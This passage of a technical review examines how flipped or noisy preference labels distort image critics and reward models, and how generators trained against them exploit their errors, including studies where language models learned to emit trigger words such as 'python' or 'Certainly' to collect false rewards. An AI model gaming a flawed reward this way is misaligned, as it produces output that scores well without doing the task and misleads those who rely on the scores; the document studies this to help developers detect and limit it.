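However clear the difference between two images, $\tilde p$ can't exceed 0.8, so the learned gap can't exceed $\log 4$, or about 1.39. With 10% flips the maximum gap is about 2.2, and with 30% it is about 0.85.

This ceiling makes the best images hard to tell apart. Suppose a good image truly scores 4 points above a poor one, and an excellent image scores 6 points above it. If the labels compare each only with the poor image, the critic learns gaps of 1.32 and 1.38, and the 2-point difference between good and excellent shrinks to 0.06. Adding direct comparisons between the good and excellent images would restore much of that difference, because training on those comparisons alone would produce a gap of 0.99. But a critic that gives each image a single score can't match all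 three gaps at once, so its scores fit the most common pairs in the dataset more closely than the others.

Shrinkage alone may do little harm to a generator, because GRPO's advantages stay the same when every gap between scores shrinks by the same factor. But other errors in the critic's scores don't necessarily shrink with the gaps. If the true signal halves while an unrelated bias stays the same size, the bias doubles relative to the signal.

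As with pass/fail labels, a constant flip rate below one half never changes which image the critic scores higher, but a varying rate can. Xu, Ye and colleagues argue that a constant rate is unrealistic because the chance of an annotation error depends on what the annotator sees. If a plain image without faults truly leads a glossy image with a malformed hand by 2 points, but 60% of the labels on such pairs are flipped, the critic learns to score the plain image about 0.3 points lower than the glossy one.

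### How random errors become fixed

The formulas so far assume that the critic is trained on enough labels of every kind for chance errors to average out. In a real dataset, most images have one label or a handful, and an annotator's mistake is repeated in every pass over the data.

When a kind of image has only a few examples, chance alone can give most of them wrong labels. Suppose that annotators pass 10% of faulty images at random, and that the data contains 1,000 rare kinds of faulty image with five examples each. A kind might be one fault in one style. The chance that at least three of the five labels are wrong is about 0.9%, so roughly nine kinds will have mostly wrong labels. At a 20% error rate, about 58 kinds will. A critic that follows the majority label will pass images of these kinds, even though the annotators' errors were random.

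A network large enough to tell one training image from all the others can also lower its loss by memorising that image's label, even if the label is wrong. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports mislabelled pictures even in MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard image-classification datasets. It also finds that memorising wrong labels can make a classifier vulnerable to small, deliberate changes in its input while its test accuracy stays high.

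*Fit without fear* (2021), a survey of the mathematics of models that fit every training label exactly, compares such a model to raisin bread. The bread is the large region where the model is right, and the raisins are small pockets around mislabelled examples where it is wrong. A random change to an image almost never lands in one of these pockets, so they barely affect accuracy on an ordinary test set, but a search aimed at changing the model's output finds them easily. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) shows that any method that fits every training label exactly must have abundant pockets like these if there is any label noise, even when its average error is close to the best possible.

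Whether the labels mislead the critic about a rare kind of image or about single images, the trained critic scores any given image too high or too low by a fixed amount. Scoring the image again gives the same error. Random errors in the labels have become systematic errors in the critic, and the generator is trained against the same errors in every batch.

Training several critics on the same labels and averaging them removes only some of their errors. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models, the language-model counterpart of image critics, on the same preference pairs in different orders. The models agreed on most pairs. Averaging them would cancel errors that come from the training order, but not those that come from wrong labels, because all ten models had seen the same ones.

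The theorems concern models that fit every label exactly, and the ten reward models didn't. They had trained on HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences between chatbot replies, and for about a quarter of the training pairs their average score still favoured the reply labelled as worse. The researchers also had GPT-4 choose the better reply in pairs kept out of training. Its choices matched only 16% of the labels in the group where the models' scores contradicted the labels most strongly, compared with 96% in the group where the scores matched the labels most strongly. So the models had learned the common pattern and, up to that point, had not fitted many of the labels that contradicted it.

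Longer training weakens that resistance. In another run by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, accuracy on pairs kept out of training peaked at around 4,500 steps and then fell markedly, and it also fell on a copy of those pairs that GPT-4 had relabelled. When they flipped the labels of the most suspect 10% of the training pairs, the later fall largely disappeared, which suggests that it came from fitting wrong labels.

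Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, go further and argue that ordinary training inevitably makes a reward model memorise wrong labels. They split the expected loss on an example into two parts:

$$(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\rho\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}$$

where $\rho$ is the chance that its label is wrong, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss against the right label and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}$ the loss against the wrong one. Lowering the total means lowering both. But this equation alone doesn't imply memorisation. With $\rho=0.1$ and cross-entropy loss, the total is lowest when the model gives the right label a probability of 0.9, which is shrinkage again. Memorisation starts when the model fits the one label that happens to be in the file instead of the average over labels that might have been there.

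Pan and colleagues flipped labels in the training sets of three language datasets and left the test labels alone. Ordinary training had the largest errors of all the methods they compared. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, its mean squared error was 0.089, against 0.057 for their own method. These experiments leave the same ambiguity, because a critic that had learned probabilities too close to one half, without memorising anything, would also have a high mean squared error.

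Real annotation errors in photographs may be less harmful than these theories suggest. The experiments in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) indicate that natural label noise reduces a classifier's resistance to deliberately altered inputs less than uniformly spread label noise does. Natural errors presumably cluster on ambiguous images, where the wrong label is close to correct.

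### Reward models trained on flipped labels

The most complete measurements of how flipped labels affect a critic come from language models. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) used four preference datasets and four base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They swapped the winner and the loser in a random share of the training pairs and trained a reward model on each version. With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. On two of the datasets, all four models kept more than 92%.

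Those percentages overstate how much accuracy the models kept, because random guessing is right half the time. If the best accuracy were 70%, a model that guessed at random would keep 71% of it. The weakest result, 79% for a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, would then mean an accuracy of about 55%. In most of the other results, the models had lost little accuracy.

Confidence fell much more steadily than accuracy. As the flip rate rose, the models' probabilities for the better reply moved towards 0.5 for every dataset and model size. Shrinkage explains both observations. Accuracy depends only on which of two replies scores higher, and random flips below 50% don't change that if there is enough data. They only bring the two scores closer together.

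Shen and colleagues also found that flipping labels improved calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. On UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets, the average mismatch fell from 0.183 with no added flips to 0.086 with 30%. The original model was overconfident on the benchmark, and the flips happened to correct this by pulling its probabilities towards 0.5. As they point out, a model that answers 0.5 to everything can have no mismatch, so good calibration doesn't show that the labels were good.

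*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the experiment on HH-RLHF with two reward models, of 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and measured the score gaps directly. With 10% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but the model chose differently from the one trained on the original labels in 11% of the test pairs. Most of those changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure because nearly as many went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

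The average gap between the winner's and the loser's score halved at a flip rate of about 16% for the small model and 33% for the large one. The formula for a well-fitted critic predicts halving at about 25% for small gaps and at lower rates for large ones, so it fits the small model but not the large one. Wu suggests that greater capacity makes a model more robust. The halving points may also be inaccurate, because each comes from a smooth curve through only five flip rates.

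Flipping labels uniformly at random made the model unsure rather than teaching it the opposite preference. With the original labels, the model was both confident and right on 39% of test pairs. With half the labels flipped, that share fell to almost zero, while the share on which it was confident and wrong did not rise.

Flipped labels made the model rely more on a superficial property, the length of a reply. The correlation between length and score was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10% flipped and 0.29 with 30% flipped. With half of the labels flipped, they contained nothing to learn, but the model's ranking still followed length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. An existing bias accounts for more of the score when the signal around it weakens. If image critics behave in the same way, random label noise could strengthen a bias towards saturated colours or smooth skin even if no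 label favours them, but these experiments cover only text.

Which pairs are mislabelled matters at least as much as how many. Wu flipped 30% of the labels in two other ways. Flipping the pairs with the largest score gaps left most of the signal intact, but flipping those with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. This is worrying for image data, where near-ties are the pairs most likely to be mislabelled. It is also hard to reconcile with Wang, Zheng and colleagues' finding that a reward model learns almost nothing when trained only on close pairs. One difference is that Wu reversed every close pair, which gives the model a consistent wrong rule about small differences. A tired annotator would get about half of them right, so the errors would not form a consistent rule.

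*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) used graded labels, training reward models based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on corrupted versions of HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels and 75.7% when half of them were random. Labels with a "systematic shift" gave between 80.8% and 84.6%. If the shift moved all labels in the same direction, as the name suggests, it would hardly change their order. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested errors tied to one property of the content, comparing random flips with flips chosen so that shorter replies win. It used language models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. At flip rates of 20% and above, the length-based flips made Dr.DPO, a method that explicitly models label noise, perform worse than ordinary DPO. Corrections designed for random noise can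 therefore reduce performance when the errors follow a pattern.

More data helps against random flips, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which noisy labels were drawn once and then kept fixed, and 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions. The trend seen with clean labels persisted, though the fit was slightly looser. The paper's theory predicts the same trend for noisy labels only when there are more comparisons, and the paper suggests the fit was looser because averaging out the noise takes more samples.

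### Wrong labels in the test set

Held-out accuracy compares the critic with test labels, which usually come from the same annotators as the training labels and contain the same kinds of error. Suppose that a share $e$ of the test labels is wrong, and that these errors have nothing to do with the critic's own. A critic with true accuracy $A$ then gets a measured accuracy of

$$M=(1-e)\,A+e\,(1-A)=e+(1-2e)\,A$$

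With 20% of the test labels wrong, a perfect critic scores 80%. A critic that is right 90% of the time scores 74%, and one that is right 85% of the time scores 71%, so the true difference of 5 points shrinks to 3. A developer would need nearly three times as many test pairs to tell the two critics apart as reliably as with clean labels.

Differences in taste also limit a critic's measured accuracy. If 72% of people prefer the same image in a pair like the cat-girl one, and the test label records one person's choice, no critic can agree with more than 72% of such labels on average.

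Test labels can also overstate a critic's accuracy when the critic has learned the annotators' mistakes. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested their reward models on three versions of the HH-RLHF test data: the original labels, labels from GPT-4, and only the pairs where the two agreed. On the original labels, ordinary training reached a higher peak than the methods that suppress suspect labels. That advantage disappeared on the other two versions, and they conclude that it came from fitting noise. GPT-4 makes mistakes too, but it had no part in the original annotation, so it is less likely to repeat the annotators' mistakes.

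A test set labelled by the same annotators as the training data could mislead someone choosing between critics. In the toy example, 98% of images are ordinary and 2% are glossy with artifacts. Consider two critics that give pass or fail verdicts and differ only on the glossy images. The first passes them, as it learned to do from its training labels, and the second fails them. Measured against the truth, the second is more accurate, at 95.0% to 93.2%. On the annotators' test set, the first scores higher, at 86.1% to 84.5%, and its measured accuracy is highest on the glossy images.

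## Why does a generator find errors that a test set misses?

Held-out accuracy gives every test image the same weight, so errors on a rare kind of image have little effect on it. In the toy example, the glossy images with overlooked artifacts are 2% of the data, so passing all of them barely lowers the critic's accuracy. A generator trained against the critic makes more of whatever scores highest, so an error that was rare in the test set can become common in the generator's output.

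### How 2% can grow to 59%

The best solution of the KL-regularised objective, from which the derivation of DPO starts, depends on the critic's score and on β, the strength of the penalty:

$$\pi^*(x\mid c)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(c,x)/\beta}}{Z(c)}$$

The critic in the toy example gives glossy images with artifacts a score of 0.9025 and ordinary images that look clean a score of 0.86. Suppose the reference model makes 2% glossy images with artifacts and 98% ordinary images that look clean. Training to the optimum then multiplies the odds of a glossy image by exp(0.0425/β):

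| β | Odds multiplied by | Glossy images with artifacts | Critic's average score | Truly clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1 | 2% | 0.861 | 93% |
| 0.05 | 2.3 | 4.6% | 0.862 | 91% |
| 0.02 | 8.4 | 15% | 0.866 | 82% |
| 0.01 | 70 | 59% | 0.885 | 42% |

The critic's average score rises by only 0.024 from the first row to the last, while the share of truly clean images falls by more than half. The critic passes every image in this example, so its accuracy on the generator's output falls from 93% to 42%, although the critic hasn't changed.

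The growth depends on the score gap divided by β, so a value of β that is safe for one critic may be far too low for another whose scores are more spread out. Even if only one image in 1,000 were glossy, glossy images would make up 83% of the output at β = 0.005, while a test set of 1,000 images would contain about one.

Early results can still look good. Suppose 58% of the reference model's images are ordinary and look clean, 40% are ordinary with artifacts, which the critic scores at 0.14, and 2% are glossy with artifacts. At β = 0.05, the ordinary images with artifacts almost disappear, and the share of truly clean images rises from 57% to 88%. At β = 0.01, glossy images make up 71% of the output, and the truly clean share drops to 31%.

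The penalty limits this growth only if the reference model stays fixed. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same exponential form for an update that penalises distance from the current generator. With a fixed critic, the multipliers of successive updates compound, so five such updates at β = 0.05 have the same effect as one at β = 0.01.

Best-of-n selection also amplifies the error. If 2% of generated images are glossy and the critic always scores them above the others, the chance of selecting a glossy image is $1-0.98^n$, which is 28% for 16 images and 73% for 64.

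A better generator can also make a critic less accurate, even if the generator was not trained against that critic. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers for language models, reports on one checker that works without reference answers. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing them became stronger.

### Random errors and the index J

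Random errors in a reward have a much milder effect. Suppose that a critic gives each image a reward of 1 or 0, and that its errors depend only on whether the image is truly good. A good image then earns an average reward of 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a bad image earns the false-positive rate. The difference between them is

$$J=1-\text{false-positive rate}-\text{false-negative rate}$$

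Statisticians call this Youden's index. It has the same form as the slope $1-a-b$ in the formula for what a critic learns from noisy labels, but the rates here describe the critic's verdicts rather than the labels.

In GRPO's advantages, the part of the reward that good and bad images share cancels out. For large groups, with σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, the gap between the average advantages of good and bad images is

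$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A\mid\text{good}]-\mathbb{E}[\hat A\mid\text{bad}]=\frac{J}{\sigma}$$

If half of the images are good, a perfect critic gives a gap of 2. With a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 10%, J is 0.7 and the gap is about 1.4. The update still points in the right direction but is weaker.

Rad and colleagues turn this into an equation for the share $p$ of bad outputs during training. With only two kinds of output, good and bad, and a learning rate $\eta$, it is

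$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

A positive J drives the share of bad outputs towards zero, a J of zero leaves it unchanged on average, and a negative J drives it towards one. Halving J roughly doubles the number of steps needed. Noise that leaves J positive therefore slows learning without changing its eventual result. By this reasoning, even the direct answers that Burgess and colleagues got from GPT-4o, with a J of about 0.1, would slowly improve a generator if their errors were random.

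In a test of the theory, a language model with 3 billion parameters was trained to write Python programs while the verdicts of the unit tests were flipped at random. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. After 1,410 steps it solved 20.8% with correct verdicts, 18.6% with J = 0.7, 13.4% with J = 0 and 0.16% with J = −0.1. As the theory predicts, the model improved when J was positive and got worse when J was negative. The runs were too short to show whether the models trained on noisy verdicts would eventually have caught up.

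At J = 0.3, the model reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when they were all false positives. The σ term in the equation may explain the gap. When 87% of outputs are wrong, a checker that makes only false negatives rarely gives a reward, and σ is about 0.19. A checker that makes only false positives rewards most outputs, and σ is about 0.44. The smaller σ makes the first updates more than twice as large with false negatives.

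These experiments used no KL penalty. With a KL penalty, training settles where the reward balances the pull toward the reference model, and a smaller J moves that point closer to the reference. Random errors can then lower the final quality as well as slow training. This matters for image generators because developers often train them with a KL penalty.

A high J does not rule out errors that cluster on one kind of image. For the reference model whose output is 40% ordinary images with artifacts, the critic's false-positive rate is about 11% and its false-negative rate about 3.5%, so J is 0.85. These errors would hardly affect training if they were random, but many of the false positives are glossy images, and the generator can make more of those.

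A trained critic makes the same error every time it scores a given image, so its errors behave like random errors only if they are unrelated to anything the generator can learn to produce.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors in a setting where they knew every correct answer. They trained language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a variant of GRPO with four answers per problem and up to 500 steps. The checker was exact except for one error that they built into it. They then tested the models on 500 new problems, with these results for the share of attempts that were correct:

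| Checker used in training | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo3, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Always right | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Also passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
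| Also passes any answer with the word "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Also passes any answer with the word "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors and the systematic false negative mostly delayed learning, although OLMo3 still ended well below its clean result when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. The systematic false positives did more lasting damage. Accuracy improved and then stalled when the checker accepted near misses or the word "Certainly", and it collapsed when the checker accepted "python". After training with different checkers, two copies of Qwen3 that both started at 20.6% scored 85.6% and 0.6%.

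The run that accepted near misses plateaued because the checker was passing nearly every answer by about step 50. When all four answers to a problem get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

The collapse came from what the model wrote alongside the trigger word. When the trigger was "Certainly", the model began its answer with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote something resembling a program and made up a number as the program's output. The reward reinforced the whole way of answering, including the made-up number.

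The overall error rate didn't predict the damage. Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. It made fewer errors at the start than the two-sided version but gave worse results, probably because it pushed the model towards consistently guessing too high or too low.

The effect depended heavily on how reliably the trigger worked. When "python" earned the false reward only 80% of the time, learning was much slower but didn't collapse completely. At 50%, the model stopped exploiting the error and learned almost normally.

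Systematic false negatives did surprisingly little harm. When one checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3 filled its answers with repeated English words, which made the language detector misidentify the language. Both models then learned to do the sums. But the study measured only whether the sums were right, and an image generator that avoided a critic's false negatives could lose something people want. For example, Wang and colleagues' early detector, which flagged nearly every hand, would reward a generator for hiding hands.

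The qualitative results held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. Using the exact checker once every ten steps mostly let the model improve late instead of plateauing, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. Even then, in most cases the model kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

### Which triggers take over?

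To explain why "Certainly" and "python" had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i\in S_t}A^*(y_i)$$

$S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and $A^*$ is the advantage each output would have under an exact checker. The value is positive when outputs with the trigger are better than average and negative when they are worse.

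They measured this value for three-word phrases in the untrained model's answers. They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 phrases, with a checker that passed any answer containing it. All the phrases occurred in between 5% and 15% of the answers at the start. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Product | Final accuracy |
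|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.011 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.033 | 68% |

A common phrase that appeared with bad answers led to collapse. A rarer phrase with nearly the same conditional advantage did no damage, because the model learned to answer correctly and the phrase disappeared. Phrases that appeared with good answers spread with them, whether they were common or rare at the start, and accuracy stalled.

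Gupta and Joshi summarize this as a rule that the damage follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. The product separates the collapse from the harmless case, but damage doesn't simply scale with it, since the best of these four results came from a slightly negative product and the worst from a more negative one. Egashira and colleagues treat the two quantities as separate factors, which fits their data better.

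### Good enough, or destructive?

Findings on noisy rewards for language models seem incompatible. According to Gupta and Joshi, *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (2026) finds that flipping the verdicts on up to 15% of groups of answers keeps the best validation reward within 2 points of a clean run. *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) finds that wrong reference answers lower accuracy, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, by 1.5 points when 10% of them are wrong and by 9.8 points when all are.

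The two papers study different kinds of error. Random flips don't push the model towards any particular wrong answer, so they largely cancel out. The wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, so the checker rewarded errors the model already tended to make. The closest equivalent for an image critic would be labels that miss the generator's most common faults.

Even the more optimistic paper includes a result that should make developers of learned critics cautious. The best reward was 0.704 when a language model with 4 billion parameters did the checking, compared with 0.871 for a checker with 30 billion. Training tolerates random flips but not a learned checker's errors, which follow patterns.

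The worst outcomes in the survey come from false positives that the trained model can reliably trigger. Some language-model judges accept answers that say nothing of substance if they include certain stock phrases. In one training run against such a judge, 94% of the outputs became the same empty phrase. In another study, five of ten runs on a set of mathematics problems collapsed.

Separating the types of error resolves most of the conflict but leaves some results unexplained. One Llama model collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped, although the corresponding J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. By contrast, completely random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The model may have memorised part of that benchmark, but researchers still disagree about the cause. Of the 46 surveyed studies that train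 a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, so any specific percentage of tolerable noise may apply mainly to those models.

### False positives that did little harm

A systematic false positive is dangerous only if the generator can exploit it, and some occur where it can't easily do so. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the natural errors of MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. These tests pass some wrong programs, and they pass the same ones every time. Zhang trained one group of models on the original tests and another on about 105 extra tests per problem, keeping the problems, seeds and number of steps the same. Zhang registered the main hypotheses and the margin for a meaningful loss in advance.

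The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training, but scored 0.20 points lower on 292 held-out problems graded with the extra tests. The upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the registered margin. An audit of all 2,821 false positives in the main model found that about 48% were wrong programs, and most of the rest came from faults in the extra tests.

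GRPO compares outputs within a group, which helps explain why the errors didn't spread. A wrong program that passed earned the same reward as a correct one, so it had no advantage over a correct program in the same group. All the passes were false in only 12% to 14% of the groups that had at least one pass.

The wrong programs had no common trigger. For the problem that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 truly wrong programs were different. Untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, and the share of false positives did not grow during training. Auditing 16 programs per problem before training predicted fairly well which problems would have the most false positives (rank correlation 0.80).

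This result covers models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 400 steps. Zhang looked separately at 47 of the held-out problems whose original tests were weak, and the main model ended 1.6 points behind on them. However, five problems produced most of that gap, and the pattern didn't repeat cleanly in two other model families.

### What carries over to images by argument

The exponential formula applies to images because it makes no assumption about what the generator produces, but it describes the end point of optimisation, and real training often stops earlier. The result for J also applies to images if the critic gives pass/fail rewards with random errors, because image generators trained with GRPO use the same advantages. The experiments on J, triggers and leaky tests all used language models, so applying their findings to images relies on analogy.

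Most image critics give a continuous score, which makes them more vulnerable than pass/fail critics because a false positive can score higher than a good image. Suppose a group contains three ordinary clean images that each score 0.86 and one glossy image with artifacts that scores 0.9025. The glossy image gets an advantage of 1.73, and each clean image gets −0.58. A pass/fail critic would pass all four, so the generator would learn nothing from the group.

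GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so a tiny lead would give the same advantages as a large one. A trigger can therefore keep spreading even after every image in the group would count as a pass. The plateau in the arithmetic study depended on rewards being capped at 1. A Bradley-Terry critic's scores have no cap, so training could keep pushing the generator towards the critic's errors.

A generator should also gain more from a critic's error when the feature that triggers it fits many prompts. A glossy finish, for example, can appear in an image for almost any prompt. If a critic wrongly passes a malformed teapot only in one particular arrangement, the generator gains little from that error elsewhere. This suggests looking first for errors tied to style, colour, lighting or composition. The failures observed in generators trained on real image critics test that expectation more directly.

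### The critic's gradient opens another route

Policy gradients and best-of-n selection can favour only images that the generator has already produced. This can protect a model from a checker's errors. In the arithmetic study, an instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote "python", so the checker's error had no effect on it. Backpropagation through the critic removes this protection, because the gradient points towards a higher score even if the generator has not yet produced an image that benefits from the error.

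For a small change δ to an image $x$, the score changes by approximately $\delta\cdot\nabla r(x)$. Among all changes of length ρ, the one along the gradient raises the score most, by about $\rho\|\nabla r(x)\|$. A change in a random direction typically raises or lowers it by about $\rho\|\nabla r(x)\|/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. A 512 by 512 colour image has 786,432 pixel values, so a change along the gradient moves the score almost 900 times as much as a typical random change of the same size.

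The pockets of error around memorised labels could affect training in this way. But the generator can't change each image independently, because it uses the same weights for all of them. Training therefore favours changes that raise the score for many images.

Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (CVPR 2026), tested this route on image generators. They call a critic sharp around an image if a small change can lower its score a lot, and they measure this as

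$$S=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[r(x)-\min_{\|\epsilon\|<\rho}r(x+\epsilon)\Big]$$

In one experiment, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was fine-tuned by backpropagating the HPS v2 score, and sharpness was tracked during training. PickScore and ImageReward, two critics not used in the training, served as proxies for human judgement. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. All three measures could have changed together simply because training continued, so these correlations alone don't show that sharpness caused the decline in the two critics' scores.

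Their intervention is stronger evidence. Instead of raising the score of the image itself, they raise approximately the lowest score in its neighbourhood:

$$\tilde r(x)\approx r\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|}\right)$$

A narrow spike in the critic's score then gives the generator little reward, because a small change to the image loses the gain. The same idea is also applied to small changes in the generator's weights. Neither method requires retraining the critic.

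The clearest results come from AlignProp, an existing method that backpropagates the critic's score through the generation process. On the HPS v2 benchmark prompts, ordinary AlignProp raised the HPS v2.1 score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 23.57 to 24.93, but its PickScore fell from 20.55 to 20.21. ImageReward rose slightly, so the two outside critics gave conflicting evidence about whether the images had improved. With Kim and Sim's changes, the model scored 32.02 on HPS v2.1 and 21.53 on PickScore, and ImageReward rose from 0.032 to 0.528.

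In a small study with larger generators, 17 people preferred the modified method in 57% to 68% of comparisons. Kim and Sim acknowledge that the study is too small for firm conclusions and that their main measures are learned critics too. Their experiments support the claim that a critic's gradient can misdirect an image generator. But because they left the critic's training labels unchanged, the experiments don't show that wrong labels made the critic sharp.

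Flattening the score should help most against narrow errors, such as those around memorised examples. It would help little with the glossy images if the critic overrates all of them, because a slightly altered glossy image still gets a high score. A critic that resists gradient-based attacks may also still be exploitable during reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi describe a reward model for reasoning steps that withstood such attacks, but a language model trained on its scores still exploited it.

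## What happens when labels are corrupted on purpose?

If researchers flip some labels in a dataset and change nothing else, any difference between the trained generators comes from the labels or from chance. Zhang and colleagues ran this test as a pilot for Adaptive-DPO, the training method they propose in *When Preferences Diverge*. They swapped the winner and the loser in a random 10%, 20% or 30% of the preference pairs in Pick-a-Pic version 2, then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL on each resulting dataset with Diffusion-DPO. ImageReward and three other learned critics scored the results on 500 validation prompts.

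| Labels flipped | ImageReward, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Share of DPO's gain lost | ImageReward, SDXL | Share of DPO's gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | −0.15 | | 0.51 | |
| 0% | 0.16 | 0% | 0.87 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 35% | 0.79 | 22% |
| 20% | 0.00 | 52% | 0.70 | 47% |
| 30% | −0.05 | 68% | 0.66 | 58% |

Zhang and colleagues report the 52% figure, and the other percentages come from the same calculation. With 20% of labels flipped, the loss for the smaller model is 46% to 47% as measured by the three other critics.

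These losses are close to what would result if each flipped pair cancelled one unflipped pair. Early in training, a flipped pair pushes the generator in the wrong direction about as hard as an unflipped pair pushes it in the right one. With 20% flips, the net push is therefore 80 − 20 = 60% of the original, a loss of 40%. For 10% and 30% flips, the expected losses are 20% and 60%. SDXL's losses are near these values, and the smaller model's are somewhat larger. Errors already in Pick-a-Pic don't change this calculation, because random flips weaken the net signal in the original labels by the same factor.

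At 30% corruption, both generators still scored higher than before DPO. Zhang and colleagues overstate the damage when they call this a total deterioration and cite the negative ImageReward score, because zero has no special meaning on that scale.

The paper gives one number per setting, so the variation between repeated runs is unknown. For SDXL trained on the unflipped labels, one table gives a PickScore of 22.52 and another gives 22.62. The score with 10% of the labels flipped is 22.53, so it's unclear whether those flips lowered PickScore.

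The pilot also only partly tests what happens with a learned critic. DPO has no separate critic or online reward, so the generator could not find images that a misled critic overrates and make more of them. The experiment measures how much useful signal the flips remove, but not this kind of exploitation. The flips were also random, so they gave the generator no consistent wrong rule to learn.

Learned critics, not human raters, scored the generators trained on flipped labels. One of these critics, PickScore, was trained on Pick-a-Pic's own labels, so it may give higher scores to a generator that reproduces the dataset's original labeling errors.

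### How Adaptive-DPO gives suspect pairs less weight

Adaptive-DPO uses the generator itself to judge which labels look wrong. For each pair, it calculates how much training has shifted the generator towards the labelled winner:

$$\ell=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_w\mid c)}{\pi_\theta(x_l\mid c)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_w\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_l\mid c)}$$

A positive $\ell$ means that the generator has moved towards the label, and a negative one that it has moved away. The method calculates $\ell$ for $M$ copies of the generator, which are the current version and running averages of its earlier weights. It then combines two quantities:

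$$d=1-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma(15\,\ell_m),\qquad v=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\ell_m-\bar\ell\,\big)^2$$

Here $d$ is high when the copies disagree with the label, and $v$, the variance, is high when they disagree with one another. Zhang and colleagues call these "intra-annotator confidence" and "inter-annotator stability", although no annotators are involved. The pair's weight in the loss is

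$$W=\frac{1}{1+k\,d\,v}$$

with $k=10$ for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and $k=1$ for SDXL. A second term asks for a larger gap between winner and loser on pairs that look reliable, but it contributes little. Removing it lowers ImageReward from 0.43 to 0.41.

The method relies on networks learning the common pattern before they fit exceptions. A flipped pair contradicts that pattern, so the copies should disagree with its label for much of training. But because the method multiplies $d$ by $v$, a label that every copy rejects to the same degree keeps nearly its full influence, although it may be the most obvious error in the dataset. For example, with $k=10$ and $d=0.9$, a pair with a variance of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.18, while a pair with a variance of 0.01 gets 0.92.

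To check the rule, Zhang and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels and grouped the pairs by $d\,v$. The share of flipped pairs rose significantly with $d\,v$. That trend supports the rule, but it doesn't show how many flipped pairs a given cutoff would catch or how many correct ones it would penalise.

Similar methods for language models suggest how imprecise such signals can be. *Learning Where It Matters* reduces the weight of pairs whose preference margin falls sharply when the model's weights are slightly perturbed. After one epoch with 20% of the labels flipped at random, 30.1% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth were flipped, so that fifth contained only about 30% of all the flipped pairs.

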